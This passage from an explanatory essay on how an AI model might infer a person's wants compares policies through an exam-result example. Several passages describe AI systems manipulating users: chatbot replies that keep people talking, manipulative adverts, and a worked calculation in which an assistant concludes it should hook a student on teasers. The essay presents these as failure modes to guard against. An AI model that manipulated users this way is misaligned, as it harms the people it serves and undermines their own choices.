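Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people cannot have learned these from observing behaviour alone. If the student stopped paying for results once she learned the booking date, most people would say she had been mistaken. This assumes that when someone changes her choice after learning a fact, she is correcting an error and not acquiring a new taste. The assumption is reasonable,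 but a designer has to build it into the system.

This finding implies that every approach to the student's exam result depends on a judgement about which of her choices, or which of her opinions about them, should count. It does not show that machines cannot learn human values.

### Count what she pays for

The simplest policy is to assume that a person who pays for early news values having it. An assistant that overrules her because the news is "useless" substitutes its idea of a good reason for hers. Such choices are hard to dismiss as careless, since people have accepted painful heat to learn the result of a coin flip. This policy also requires no theory of why she wants the news.

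This policy's main weakness is that other people, or the system itself, can influence the choices it counts. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who stayed to hear "one more thing" gave up time to do so, and under this policy they count as wanting to stay. But the researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply of any kind, and 75% of those people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly warn that a system might show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products.

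A defender can reply that the system should ignore choices that follow its own prompts and count the rest. This would deal with most teasers, and the student's earlier purchases would still count if she had asked for the news herself. It would not help if she had paid because of a false belief about resits, so the assistant would also have to correct her factual mistakes before counting her choices. With both changes the policy is much more plausible, but it no longer counts everything people pay for.

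### Count what she endorses on reflection

Another policy is to count the student's desire for information only if she stands by it after thinking it over. She might say that she is glad she paid to get her last result early, or that she wishes she had waited. This policy would protect people who click on unpleasant pictures and regret it, while still counting their curiosity about questions that interest them.

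Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that applies this idea to YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. While people browse, it occasionally asks whether they want more videos like the one they are watching, and it suggests preferences they might want to set. It then adds and removes videos and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommendations.

In a 10-day trial with 15 people, some used the full system, and others had to set their preferences and start each adjustment themselves. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the feed with the full system and 20% without it. People with the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 for the others, and the two groups found their versions about equally easy to use. This suggests that software can ask people what they want without ruining a casual activity.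 However, the trial was small and short, and a feed that matches someone's stated preferences may not make them happier.

The difficulty with this policy is that reflection does not always give the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's views of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Whoever designs the questions can therefore influence which desires pass the test. The student may decide to wait if the assistant asks how a fail would make her feel, but decide to pay if it asks how much she will wonder about the result. She might also be too embarrassed to admit that she would spend $5 on something so useless, and then think about the result all week.

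The policy can still work despite this if the assistant doesn't treat any single answer as final. It could ask on different occasions and in different words, and rely only on answers that stay the same. Barua and colleagues also treat reflection as a continuing process, because people's goals change and they often don't know what they want until they see it. But the assistant still has to act when the student's answers conflict.

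### Stay uncertain and ask

The assistant could instead keep several explanations of her purchases in mind and ask her when the answer matters. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that she is curious, a 10% chance that she dreads this result and a 20% chance that she wrongly thinks the news is useful. If it buys the result without asking, her average gain is:

0.7 × $3 − 0.1 × $9 − 0.2 × $5 = $0.20

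If the assistant asks first and learns the truth, it buys only if she is curious, and her average gain is 0.7 × $3 = $2.10. The question's instrumental value to the assistant is therefore $1.90, by the same formula that values a signal about a lottery. The assistant should ask unless the interruption would bother her more than losing $1.90. For an article that costs 10 cents, it would probably do better to guess.

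This policy loses less than the others when the assistant has misjudged her, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. The assistant cannot get its starting probabilities, or even the list of explanations to consider, from her behaviour. It also has to assume that her answer is a good guide to what she wants.

Averaging over explanations can also favour manipulation, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix. To adapt their argument to teasers, suppose honest help is worth 100 points a month to the student, and getting her hooked on teasers would reduce that to 99. The assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that whatever she wants once she is hooked is what she truly values. In that case, an endless supply of teasers would be worth 300 points, because it is so easy to provide. The average value of hooking her is then:

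0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 300 = 101

This is more than 100, so the assistant should hook her, even though it is 99% sure that this would make her worse off. The assistant can choose which desire to create, so it can look for one that is easy to satisfy.

The best reply is to judge the assistant's actions by what she wanted before it influenced her, and to give it no credit for satisfying desires it created. This is another normative assumption, and a strict version would stop a tutor from interesting her in a new subject, though she could allow exceptions by asking to be taught. The rule has the same purpose as penalizing the assistant for the uncertainty it creates, and both are easier to defend than relying on a system to weigh every unlikely explanation correctly.

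Asking can also create part of the desire the assistant is asking about. On Monday morning the student may not be thinking about her exam. A message saying "Your result is available early for $5. Do you want it?" would remind her of it, and Golman and colleagues found that people wanted answers more when a question was fresh in their minds. If she dreads the result, the reminder might also ruin her week.

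The assistant could avoid much of this by asking before she takes the exam: "If a result ever becomes available early, do you want me to get it, and how much should I spend?" She can then decide before any result is waiting, and the assistant can follow her answer on Monday without messaging her again. If she says no, it should not raise the subject until Friday unless she does.
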